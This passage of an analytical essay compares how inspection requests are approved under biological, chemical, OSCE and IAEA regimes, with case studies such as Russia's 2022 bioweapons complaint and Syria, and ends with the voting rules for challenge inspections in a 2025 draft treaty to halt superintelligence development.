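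The chemical and biological weapons treaties both ban ricin, a poison made from castor beans. Under the protocol, a state that suspected a factory of making ricin could have requested an inspection through either the protocol or the chemical treaty. The chemical treaty would have required only about ten members not to oppose the request, while the protocol would have required a majority of the votes cast, so the state would presumably have chosen the chemical treaty.

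### Why a laboratory needed more support than an attack

Many Western delegations wanted a "red light" procedure for both field and facility investigations, under which an investigation would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, wanted a "green light" procedure, under which the council would have to approve an investigation first. One option in the working draft required approval by three quarters of the council. Tóth called his compromise a "multi-tiered approach" and described an alleged attack on the requesting state's own territory as the "most serious case". Rissanen reports that the European Union was disappointed not to get a red light for every type of investigation. China called the text "one-sided" on several subjects, including this one.

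The easier rules for a state's own territory make sense, because a government that invites inspectors in bears the intrusion itself and can't use the visit to spy on a rival's factories. It could still stage an attack to blame a neighbour, which is a reason to keep some kind of vote.

The argument for requiring a stricter vote to inspect a facility than to investigate an attack starts with the evidence available to the requesting state. An attack should leave sick people, dead animals or ruined crops to examine. A request to inspect a laboratory usually rests on a belief about what its owners intend, because the convention bans agents and toxins only when they have no peaceful justification. The same equipment can be legal in one building and illegal in another, so almost any sizeable biology laboratory could come under suspicion. Many of these laboratories belong to companies with valuable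 secrets.

The limits on inspectors weaken this argument. They would have had 84 hours in the facility, and the inspected state would have had the final say on access and could have refused to let them take samples. A hostile state would therefore probably have learned little from an abusive request, which made a strict vote harder to justify. The text also allowed the council to suspend an abuser's right to request investigations or to sit on the council.

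Tóth blocked one obvious way to avoid the facility vote. If inspectors in the field suspected a particular laboratory, they couldn't enter it on their own authority. Someone entitled to request a facility investigation, such as the requesting state, would have to ask for one, and the council would vote again.

Imposing a "clarification visit", a milder procedure than an investigation, would have required more votes. When a state's declaration of its facilities looked incomplete, the organisation could have asked for an explanation and suggested a visit. If the state did not offer one, the council could have imposed it with seven days' notice, but Rissanen reports that this would have taken two thirds of the votes if there was no consensus. With 36 members voting, a state would have needed 24 votes to clear up a doubtful declaration, compared with 19 to investigate an alleged breach. The higher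 figure is probably due to some non-aligned governments' opposition to compulsory clarification visits, but it would have encouraged states to go straight to an accusation.

### Outbreaks that might be natural

Naturally occurring disease made it difficult to decide what should trigger an investigation. PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute, points out that biological agents occur in nature, so finding one does not show that somebody released it. If any outbreak could justify a request, countries with frequent epidemics would face repeated accusations.

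The Group of NAM and Other Countries' *Investigations* (1998) proposed to exclude all natural outbreaks from investigation, but governments may not know whether an outbreak is natural until someone has investigated it.

The standard example is the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a secret weapons facility, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme there. Ward (2004) writes in *The BWC Protocol* that Russian diplomats still repeated the meat story during the protocol talks. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001 and is far from neutral about Russia.

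If another outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk had happened under Tóth's text, a foreign government would have needed a majority of the votes cast to send inspectors to the city, and a second majority to get them into the laboratory. Pearson and colleagues note that its evidence could not have come only from the mass media. That rule would have blocked requests based on rumour, but press reports may be the only evidence outsiders have when a government hides an epidemic.

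The protocol would have limited the inspectors' search area to 1,000 square kilometres for human disease and 7,500 for disease in animals and plants. Extending it would have required the inspected state's agreement. A government could therefore have accepted the inspectors but kept them away from a site just outside the boundary, although their report would have recorded its refusal.

Russia and China still thought this went too far. Ward reports that both wanted to delete the provision for investigating suspicious outbreaks. Russia had begun the talks by proposing that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise an investigation. A later Russian proposal would have excluded evidence from defectors, who had been among the best sources on the Soviet programme.

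### The United States rejects the text

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that no amendment could fix it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) objected mainly to declarations and routine visits. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. States would have declared an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

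Mahley also said the draft protocol put secrets at risk. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and its companies feared that visitors could work out a plant's capacity or production methods from its layout. Rivals might also make unfounded allegations, which a company could refute only at some cost and probably after they had hurt its business.

None of these objections concerned the council's voting rules. Mahley even criticised other governments' attempts to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. If there are too many laboratories to list, that is a fair argument against relying on lists, but it could also be an argument for challenge inspections, which target suspected sites. Mahley replied that the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful,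 accurate or complete information.

Ward gives the technical reasons for this pessimism. A single room could hold enough equipment to make a dangerous quantity of some agents. A state could also take over a legitimate plant when it decided to attack and grow the agent within days, so it would not need a stockpile. Inspectors who arrived before the takeover might find nothing illegal.

Supporters of the protocol reasonably replied that it could make cheating harder even if inspectors never caught anyone filling a bomb. A 2001 commentary published by the Arms Control Association cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought that a cheating state would ideally hide its programme inside a commercial plant. If the state had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would have to build a secret site instead. It would then lose its cover story, and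 any sign of activity at the site could lead to a challenge inspection.

It is less clear whether the treaty would have succeeded if the United States had not rejected it. Some 40 countries had welcomed Tóth's text as a basis for agreement. But the negotiators worked by consensus, and Ward argues the talks were heading for failure anyway. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds, and it joined China, India and Iran in demanding compulsory consultations first. Ward had an interest in defending the American decision, but the objections he lists were real, and any one of those governments could have blocked the text. The talks stopped that summer, and as of December 2026 the convention still has no inspectors.

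### Russia brings its case to Geneva

A member that suspects a breach has two options under the convention. Under Article V, it can seek consultations, which can include a formal meeting of all members. Under Article VI, a state that "finds" a breach can complain to the Security Council, and the complaint should include all possible evidence. This is a higher standard than the concern that is enough for a request under the chemical treaty, although nobody checks whether a complaint meets it.

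Russia used both articles in 2022. It had complained for years about Ukrainian laboratories that received American money. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes a low-level disinformation campaign that Russia escalated soon after it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 13 June, Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note asking it to answer questions about the laboratories. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the Americans said the note contained no actual questions.

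Russia then requested a formal consultative meeting, only the second in the convention's history according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Delegations from 89 member states attended eight closed sessions in Geneva between 5 and 9 September (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*).

Russia's evidence included documents that it said its forces had taken from captured laboratories. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) cited a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry as the legal basis for the projects. The Russian ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) argued that judging the laboratories' work required knowing the actual state of public health in Ukraine.

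The agreement proved that the Pentagon was involved, which the United States had never hidden. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing that criticised Russia for missing evidence, includes a timeline showing that the United States gave convention members a paper on its biological threat reduction programme in November 2021 and released a video about it in March 2022. The dispute was about the purpose of the work. A public health laboratory has to handle dangerous pathogens to diagnose the diseases they cause, so one would expect to find records of such pathogens whether or not the laboratory was innocent. Comparing its work with local diseases is a more sensible test, but laboratories also prepare for diseases that have not yet arrived.

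The United States and Ukraine answered with a series of presentations. In *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, the US State Department's spokesman, Price (2022), called them thorough and said they had dispelled the allegations. In *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, the British ambassador, Liddle (2022), also rejected Russia's claims but promised that Britain would follow the process.

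No state besides Russia formally accused the United States or Ukraine of a breach, and eight gave Russia limited support, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. More than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine. Think Global Health lists China and Iran among the few that wanted further investigation.

The meeting still did not clear the United States or Ukraine. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) reports that members reached no consensus on the outcome. This was almost inevitable, because a conclusion either way would have needed the agreement of Russia, the United States and Ukraine. Russia took the report as permission to continue with its complaint, while the United States said it had won the argument.

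### Two in favour, three against, ten abstentions

In October Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council in the convention's history. It circulated a draft resolution and a 310-page document alleging military biological work in Ukraine with American support, the Daily Herald reported. Council members had about a week to study them.

The draft proposed a commission of all 15 Council members that would report by 30 November (United Nations, 2022). The commission would have had four weeks to investigate laboratories in a country at war. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the two accused states, would have helped write the findings. Ukraine, the other accused state, would have had no seat.

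On 2 November the Council rejected the draft, with 2 votes in favour, 3 against and 10 abstentions (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2022). Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said he was extremely disappointed. In the United Nations video report *UN / Ukraine Biological Weapons* (2022), he accused Western states of derailing the talks on the draft because they feared a commission that would examine Russia's material. The three countries that voted against the draft had dismissed the allegations from the start.

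The abstentions are harder to interpret. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a preview by a research group that follows the Council, described Ghana and Kenya as open to an investigation. On 27 October Ghana had told the Council that it should rely only on impartial inquiries by internationally recognised bodies with a proper mandate. A commission that included Russia and the United States would not have met that standard, so Ghana could support an investigation in principle but not this one. Other members may have doubted the evidence or distrusted Russia because of the invasion. Abstaining also let a government avoid offending either side. Because a resolution needs nine votes in favour, the ten abstentions were enough to defeat it.

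The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry* noted that UN disarmament officials had long said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. This is some evidence against Russia's accusation, but it would be stronger if the UN had been inspecting the laboratories. The weakness of Russia's own evidence is a better reason to doubt the accusation. Russia had held some of the laboratories and had months to prepare, but it persuaded only one other Council member to vote for an investigation.

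The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons without a Council vote, but Russia's complaint was about laboratories, not the use of weapons. Several delegations raised this mechanism as an alternative at the convention's review conference later that year, the observers' group BWPP reports. The debate also raised the question of whether the convention's members had the power to recommend how the Council should handle a complaint. The conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group was still negotiating its final report at its ninth session, according to a United Nations transcript.

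### Screening by veto

The Council stopped a request that most governments seem to have thought weak, but it didn't examine the evidence or rule that the complaint was abusive. It had no inspectors or scientific staff of its own to assess 310 pages on microbiology. Governments that had believed Russia before the vote had little reason to change their minds, and Polyanskiy could present the defeat as proof that the West had something to hide.

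Russia also faced no formal penalty, since neither Article V nor Article VI provides for one. Under Tóth's text, the council could have considered suspending Russia's right to request investigations. SIPRI reports that Russia kept making its allegations in every forum on biological weapons in 2023.

Impartial inspectors might have answered the accusation better. They could have compared the laboratories' equipment and records with the work Ukraine described, and a clean report might have satisfied a government like Ghana's. It would probably not have satisfied Russia, which could have replied that Ukraine had removed the evidence since February. Inspectors would also have struggled to check papers that Russian soldiers said they had found in buildings under Russian control. The United States had warned in 2001 that refuting unfounded allegations would be costly, yet in 2022 it had to spend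 a week refuting them in Geneva without any inspectors' findings to support its case.

The draft failed on 2 November because it was seven votes short of the nine it needed, so the vetoes made no difference. But if seven of the ten elected members had also voted for it, the United States alone could still have blocked the investigation. Under the chemical treaty and the test ban, the accused state has no vote. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on its peaceful settlement, but Russia and the United States both voted on this draft.

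A veto can block a well-founded complaint as easily as a baseless one. If the United States lodged a complaint under Article VI with photographs of a Russian weapons laboratory and a confession from its director, Russia could block it alone, even if the 14 Council members other than Russia all supported it. A smaller country with no ally among the five permanent members would lack this protection, even if the case against it were much weaker.

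## Inspections that need no vote: quotas, co-sponsors and agency staff

Nobody inspected the Ukrainian laboratories in 2022, because Russia's complaint failed in a Security Council vote. Some inspection systems need no vote and guard against abuse in other ways. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, the United States and almost all of Europe, limits military inspections with a yearly quota and has a ten-state rule for human rights missions. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, the staff can request access themselves.

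### The Vienna Document: three inspections a year

The Vienna Document is an OSCE agreement under which states exchange data on their forces, announce large exercises in advance and let foreign inspectors in. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year, according to the OSCE. The requesting state doesn't need a council's approval or have to show that anyone has broken a rule.

Inspectors can check, for instance, whether an exercise is larger than the host has admitted. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, a state must give notice of any activity that involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, and must invite observers once it reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A government could try to avoid observers by splitting a 20,000-troop exercise into parts and calling each one a separate event. Inspectors might notice that the parts belong together.

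States also host evaluation visits, which check the data they have exchanged. Every state must accept at least one a year, and those with the most military units must accept up to 15. The inspection quota doesn't depend on the number of units, so Luxembourg and Russia each have to accept three a year.

Any of the other 56 states may request an inspection, but the host can refuse a fourth inspection in the same year, or a second from the same country. A hostile neighbour therefore gets at most one visit a year. Under such a rule, Israel would have had much less reason to fear, as it did during the test-ban talks, that its neighbours would demand one inspection after another. States also have a reason to avoid frivolous requests, since each one uses up a visit that their own allies may want.

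The quota limits how many inspections a state must accept, so the requesting states compete for them. For a country that many others want to watch, such as Russia, the three visits have tended to run out early in the year. This gives governments a reason to inspect in January without any particular suspicion, because if they wait for one, there may be no visits left. If the three teams come in January, February and March, the host knows that it need not accept another inspection for nine months. It may accept extra inspections, but it won't if it has something to hide. A government friendly to the host could also use one of the visits and look at very little.

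Negotiators could reduce this problem by reserving one visit for the second half of the year. They could also give each state its own quota of inspections to demand. If every OSCE state had the right to one inspection of every other, no state could use up another's chance, but an unpopular state might have to host 56 teams. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence also has a yearly limit, but combines it with a vote.

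### What happened to the quota after 2020

The Arms Control Association reports that many states stopped hosting inspections in 2020, "allegedly" because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic was a real obstacle at first, but it became a less convincing reason each year. It also let governments keep inspectors out without openly refusing them.

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again that winter. In April and December, several governments used another part of the Vienna Document, which lets a state ask for an explanation of unusual military activity and then call a meeting. This procedure leads to talks and recommendations but does not include an inspection.

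After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, states kept exchanging military data electronically, although Russia withheld its own for 2023. The data are less useful when nobody can visit the units to check them. The Vienna Document is only politically binding and has no penalty for states that stop taking part. Its members have also failed to modernise it. Russia proposed changes before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest. When NATO members later became more willing, Russia withdrew its proposals.

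Three inspections would probably not have changed much in the winter of 2021. Commercial satellites had already photographed the Russian forces, but Russia's intentions were still unclear, and inspectors can't learn those by counting tanks. Still, the system's record is discouraging for anyone who hopes routine inspections will survive a crisis, because they had already lapsed when suspicion was greatest.

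### The Moscow Mechanism: nine supporters and a report

The OSCE takes most of its decisions by consensus, so a single member can block them. Security and Human Rights Monitor reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the organisation had no approved budget, no agreed chair for 2024 and no field missions left in Ukraine because Russia had refused to extend their mandates. Members responded by making more use of the Moscow Mechanism, a human rights procedure from 1991 that doesn't require consensus.

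In the mild form of the procedure, a state may invite up to three experts to look at a problem on its own territory. It picks them from a standing list, but the text adopted by the CSCE, as the OSCE was then called, bars it from choosing its own nationals or anyone it put on the list. In a harsher form, a group of six or more states can start a mission, according to the OSCE's *Additional Ministerial Meeting held in Moscow*. They normally have to ask the accused state first whether it will invite experts. If a state believes the threat to human rights is particularly serious, it can skip that step with the support of nine others, and the accused state can't stop the mission.

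*Human dimension mechanism*, from the OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR), lists 17 uses of the mechanism up to 29 January 2026, seven between 1992 and 2011 and ten since November 2018. Estonia and Moldova invited experts to examine their own laws. Five requests concerned Russia's war in Ukraine, and the requesting states consulted Ukraine first. Seven others had enough supporters to meet the ten-state rule and concerned a government's treatment of the people it governed.

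| Date | Accused government | States behind the request |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | Turkmenistan | 10 |
| April 2011 | Belarus | 14 |
| November 2018 | Russia, over Chechnya | 16 |
| September 2020 | Belarus | 17 |
| July 2022 | Russia | 38 |
| March 2023 | Belarus | 38 |
| January 2026 | Georgia | 23 |

Only the request about Turkmenistan had exactly the minimum number of supporters. The United States joined the first six requests but not the one about Georgia, which still had more than twice the number it needed. The rule therefore doesn't depend on any one powerful government, which is an advantage over the Security Council.

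A state needs allies to impose a mission of experts under the OSCE mechanism. Western and central European states can find ten sponsors for almost any request they care about, while Russia would struggle to find nine partners. In 1999 Russia invoked the mechanism alone over NATO's military operation in Yugoslavia, but it couldn't impose a mission by itself. A small country with good evidence and few allies would have the same difficulty.

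The rule looks fairly good at screening out weak accusations. Eight governments gave Russia limited support over the Ukrainian laboratories in 2022. Even if all eight had signed a formal request with Russia, it would have been one name short of ten. Co-sponsors publicly sign an accusation and share the blame if it proves baseless, so a government is likely to think harder before signing than before abstaining.

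States that share the blame for a request by co-sponsoring it can still become targets themselves. Georgia joined all five requests about the war in Ukraine, the last in July 2025. Six months later 23 states, most of them its former co-sponsors, requested a mission on Georgia. Nothing suggests this was retaliation, since their concern was events in Georgia since the spring of 2024.

### Reporting from outside

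Under the Moscow Mechanism, experts can report on a country that won't let them in, though this took time to become normal. In 1993 a mission on Serbia and Montenegro gave up its task because the Yugoslav government would not co-operate. Russia and Belarus have refused to co-operate with more recent missions, but the experts reported anyway. ODIHR has published reports from the first six missions in the table.

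These missions can also be quick. Forty-five states requested the first mission on the war in Ukraine on 3 March 2022, and OSCE members had the report on 12 April, 40 days later. In June the same number of states requested a second mission to build on the first one's findings.

The method suits human rights because much of the evidence can leave the country. Former prisoners can describe a jail from abroad, lawyers keep court papers, and governments publish their own repressive laws. The method is less suited to weapons inspections because a fermenter or a stock of munitions stays where it is. The former OPCW officials who interviewed Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi faced this limit.

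Even so, the right to report removes part of the incentive to refuse. A government that bars inspectors under an ordinary treaty can hope that there will be no findings. Under the Moscow Mechanism, the experts still publish findings, based largely on what the government's critics have told them and without the government's own account. Russia and Belarus evidently preferred this to letting the experts in. A report carries no penalty, and a government that doesn't mind the publicity can ignore it.

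### Access that agency staff can start

The IAEA's own staff can initiate a nuclear inspection. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material to the agency under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. An optional additional protocol obliges a state to declare more and open more places to inspectors. By the IAEA's count, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had such a protocol in force in 2024.

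The protocol gives staff a right to "complementary access", which they can use to check that a nuclear site holds no undeclared material or to settle a question or inconsistency in the state's declarations. If there is a question or inconsistency, the state normally gets a chance to explain first. Staff need no vote and don't have to allege a breach. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives the notice period as 24 hours, and sometimes as little as two hours.

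The ordinary safeguards agreement provides for special inspections, so the agency can demand one even where a state has rejected the protocol. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) sets out two grounds: the state has sent in a special report, for example about lost material, or the agency considers its information, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "not adequate" for it to do its job.

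| | Complementary access | Special inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | States with an additional protocol | Any state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement |
| Legal test | A check for undeclared material, or a question about a declaration | A special report, or inadequate information |
| Notice | 24 hours, sometimes two | Consultation with the state first |
| Vote by the agency's board | None | In practice, yes |
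| Recorded use | 140 in 2017, 183 in 2018, 149 in 2019 | Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993 |

Complementary access visits totaled 472 in those three years. They were a small part of the agency's work, making up about 5 percent of field verifications in 2017 and 6 percent in 2018. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* lists 149 such visits among almost 3,000 verifications that year.

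Agency staff cannot act alone once a request for an inspection becomes an accusation. According to Middle East Transparent, the IAEA can call for a special inspection but in practice needs the approval of its board of governors, which has 35 member states.

### Two special inspections, and none in Syria

The "not adequate" test is easy to meet, because the agency doesn't have to show that a state has cheated or even that it probably has. If the law were the main obstacle, special inspections ought to be fairly common.

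In 1992 Romania's new government asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for a special inspection to clear up secret plutonium experiments conducted under Nicolae Ceaușescu. It went smoothly and drew little attention. A year later the agency demanded access in North Korea, whose first declaration contained inaccuracies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the agency learned of them partly from information the United States had supplied. The board approved the inspection, but North Korea refused it, and the case went to the Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

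According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), this refusal left the agency hesitant to ask for such access elsewhere, even when it had a strong case. The board had also said in the early 1990s that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". In the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Olli Heinonen, who had just left his post as the IAEA's chief inspector, objected to how people read that phrase. He argued that special inspections would be rare because most states co-operate, and that the agency should use them whenever a state does not.

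Syria was the obvious candidate for a special inspection. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir al-Zour that was very probably an undeclared reactor for making plutonium. IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles there, and satellite images and purchase records also pointed to a reactor. Syria then kept the agency away from other sites that might have been connected to it. Because Syria had no additional protocol, agency staff couldn't use complementary access. They could ask for voluntary access or demand a special inspection.

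For years the agency made requests to Syria that were not legally binding. The Carnegie Endowment argued in February 2009 that the agency should make them binding by invoking a special inspection. By November 2010 Heinonen and the United States were also pointing to this option. That month Heinonen's successor, Herman Nackaerts, called special inspections "a normal tool" and said the agency wanted to "lower the threshold" for them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010). He would not discuss particular countries, and no special inspection of Syria followed.

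In June 2011 the board instead declared Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The board's vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. Seventeen is one short of a majority of the 35 members, so the decision passed only because a majority of the votes cast was enough.

The agency's caution is understandable, because Syria would probably have refused, as North Korea had, and had long since cleared the bombed site. But a refusal would have given the board a clear breach to act on much earlier than 2011. Instead the question stayed open, and Davenport (2020) reported in *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* that the agency was still pressing Syria for co-operation in 2019. Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) mentions renewed inspection efforts in Syria, but by then Assad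 had fallen.

Letting staff rather than governments trigger inspections therefore removes only part of the political risk. Staff have no trade deals to protect, but a public refusal damages their institution. They also still need governments' information. Israel bombed the building in Syria before bringing its information to the IAEA, and the agency's director-general said afterwards that countries with information about a secret programme should share it with the agency. Some proposals for AI would let an alarm from a monitoring system start an inspection without any human decision.

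### Does the neutral label help?

Complementary access is routine and special inspections are very rare, though inspectors might do much the same things on either kind of visit. One explanation is that states find complementary access easier to accept because of how it is labeled. A request to settle a question about a declaration is not an accusation, and a state that receives one knows that dozens of others get them too. Alternatively, complementary access may be common because it is mostly used in states that would let inspectors in anyway.

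Much of this is clearly a selection effect. A state has to accept the additional protocol before agency staff can use complementary access, and a government with a secret reactor has an obvious reason not to. If a state co-operates, the agency may not need special inspections, its strongest power. Heinonen gives the examples of South Korea and Libya, which had both failed to report nuclear activities. The agency could have demanded special inspections, but both states gave it the access it wanted.

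The yearly totals also include many undemanding visits. Iran received 33 of the 149 visits in 2019, and some 130 other states with a protocol received the remaining 116, an average of less than one each.

Iran is the best evidence for the label, because it was a hard case and the agency used the milder tool. In 2019 staff had questions about four places that Iran had never declared. They visited three of them under complementary access, Turquzabad that year and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, according to the IAEA (2025). They found man-made uranium particles at each. Davenport notes that by February 2020 Iran had not complied with every request to visit undeclared places, so the agency had to push for access. Inspectors still got into three suspected sites in a country that might well have treated a special inspection as an act of hostility.

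Handling refusals quietly may matter as much as the name. In 2019 three states kept inspectors out of certain areas in declared facilities, and five didn't give access on time. The agency did not name them in its yearly report, which it circulates only to members. An unnamed government can change its mind without backing down in public. North Korea had no such chance in 1993, because its refusal went straight to the board and then to the Security Council.

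However, a new description isn't enough. Nackaerts called the special inspection a normal tool in 2010, but it remained as unusual as before. Complementary access came to seem routine because staff requested it in friendly countries year after year, so a request to Iran looked like part of a pattern. The agency could have made special inspections routine in the same way, by carrying out a few in states that, like Romania, didn't mind. After 1993, each year without a special inspection made the next one harder to request, much as Tucker feared would happen with chemical weapons inspections.

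Complementary access, the milder tool, also had limits in Iran. Inspectors found the particles, but their right to visit didn't oblige Iran to explain them credibly. IAEA director-general Rafael Grossi told the board in June 2025 that the agency had been seeking explanations since finding them. Iran had stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, which ended complementary access there. The agency didn't demand a special inspection over the next four years, although it still could have.

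In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran had declared these sites, and the agency had a clear right to inspect them without a special procedure. At a board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors had not been inside any of the bombed sites for 17 months.

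## The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence: a majority vote and an annual limit

As of December 2026, no AI agreement in force gives one state the right to demand an inspection in another. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, did not create that right. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, but the United States and China did not. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) labels the text a diplomatic statement. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

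On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Governments have not yet agreed on anything in response.

GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention as the first binding international AI treaty. Its members report on their own compliance, and none has a right to inspect another. They may also exempt activities that protect national security, according to Crowell's *Council of Europe's First Legally Binding International Treaty on AI*. This exemption would probably cover a secret military project, the kind other governments would most want to inspect.

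Rules for challenge inspections of AI sites exist only in proposals. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It has two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published in November 2025.

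Both versions of the draft agreement would ban large training runs and require states to move any cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Both versions also provide for challenge inspections of suspected sites, but they differ on who decides.

| | Web version | November 2025 paper |
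|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members | The United States and China, at first |
| To approve an inspection | A majority | Both must agree |
| Access after approval | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Yearly limit in one country | 20 | 20 |
| To change the limit | A majority | Both must agree |

### What makes information credible

Article X of *If Anyone Builds It* allows a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". A member state can request one. The council can also act without a request, based on an analysis from the agency's Information Consolidation division, which collects reports from governments and whistleblowers.

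The second route improves on the chemical treaty, under which only a member state can start a challenge inspection. An engineer who knows about a hidden data centre could write to the agency directly, without any government having to make the accusation. The draft also requires members to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

The draft is fairly specific about what counts as a dangerous activity. An undeclared cluster would qualify, even one of only three eight-chip servers in the same building. But the draft doesn't define "credible", list what a request must contain, or say whether one informant is enough. It doesn't exclude any type of source, and it defines national technical means to include cyber and signals intelligence. Intercepted communications could therefore clearly support a request, as long as the state obtained them in line with international law.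 The test-ban negotiators never settled whether they could.

In practice the council would decide what is credible. It could ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. The chemical treaty's evidence threshold is just as vague, but a requesting state needs only about ten members not to oppose it. Under the web version of the draft agreement, a majority must believe the requesting state, so the lack of a standard hurts that state more.

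The division must protect the information governments give it, and the annotations suggest adopting the "third party rule" used by intelligence agencies, under which nobody passes on information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. A government could then show the division an intercept but refuse to let the council see it. Council members would have to rely on the division's account when they vote, and the draft doesn't say whether the division may vouch for evidence it can't share.

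It is also unclear whether a state must ask for an explanation first. Under the draft's Article XI, a state with a concern notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the concern remains, the first state may request a challenge inspection. Article X allows a request without mentioning this step, so a state can probably skip it, but an accused government would surely argue otherwise. The draft takes the idea from the chemical treaty but halves the ten-day deadline because digital developments spread quickly. It adds that even five days may be too long, which is probably true when an operator only has to move a few racks of chips.

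### Eight votes, or perhaps six

In the web version, the executive council has the same make-up as the UN Security Council, with the same five permanent members and ten others who serve two-year terms, but no member has a veto.

An inspection needs "approval by a majority of the Executive Council", which makes this a green-light filter. The phrase most naturally means a majority of all 15 members, or eight votes, but it might mean a majority of the votes cast. If Anyone Builds It explains that the voting procedures follow the statute of the IAEA, whose board counted only the votes cast when it reported Syria in 2011. The draft requires ten members to be present, so under that rule six votes would be enough if exactly ten came and all of them voted.

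Another paragraph requires the council to seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those "present and voting". This seems to concern revisions to technical rules, because the paragraph later refers to accepting "the changes". It might also cover inspections, since sending inspectors into a country sounds like a matter of substance, as China's ambassador argued in 1996. If so, it settles how to count the votes and sets a rough deadline. Otherwise, the council has no deadline and could leave a request undecided for months.

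To see how much the method of counting votes matters, suppose the United States requests an inspection in China. Seven members vote in favour, including the United States, three vote against, including China, and five abstain. The draft doesn't bar the two states from voting, but the table also shows the result if they were barred. The last row applies the chemical treaty's rule to the same council. Under that rule, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes.

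| Rule | Both states vote: 7 to 3 | Neither votes: 6 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 15 members | Stopped, one vote short | Stopped, two votes short |
| Majority of the votes cast | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Three quarters of all members needed to stop it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

If approval takes eight votes, letting both the requesting state and the state to be inspected vote helps any requesting state that has a seat, because only votes in favour count. The five permanent members always have a seat, so each must persuade only seven other governments, while a country without a seat must persuade eight.

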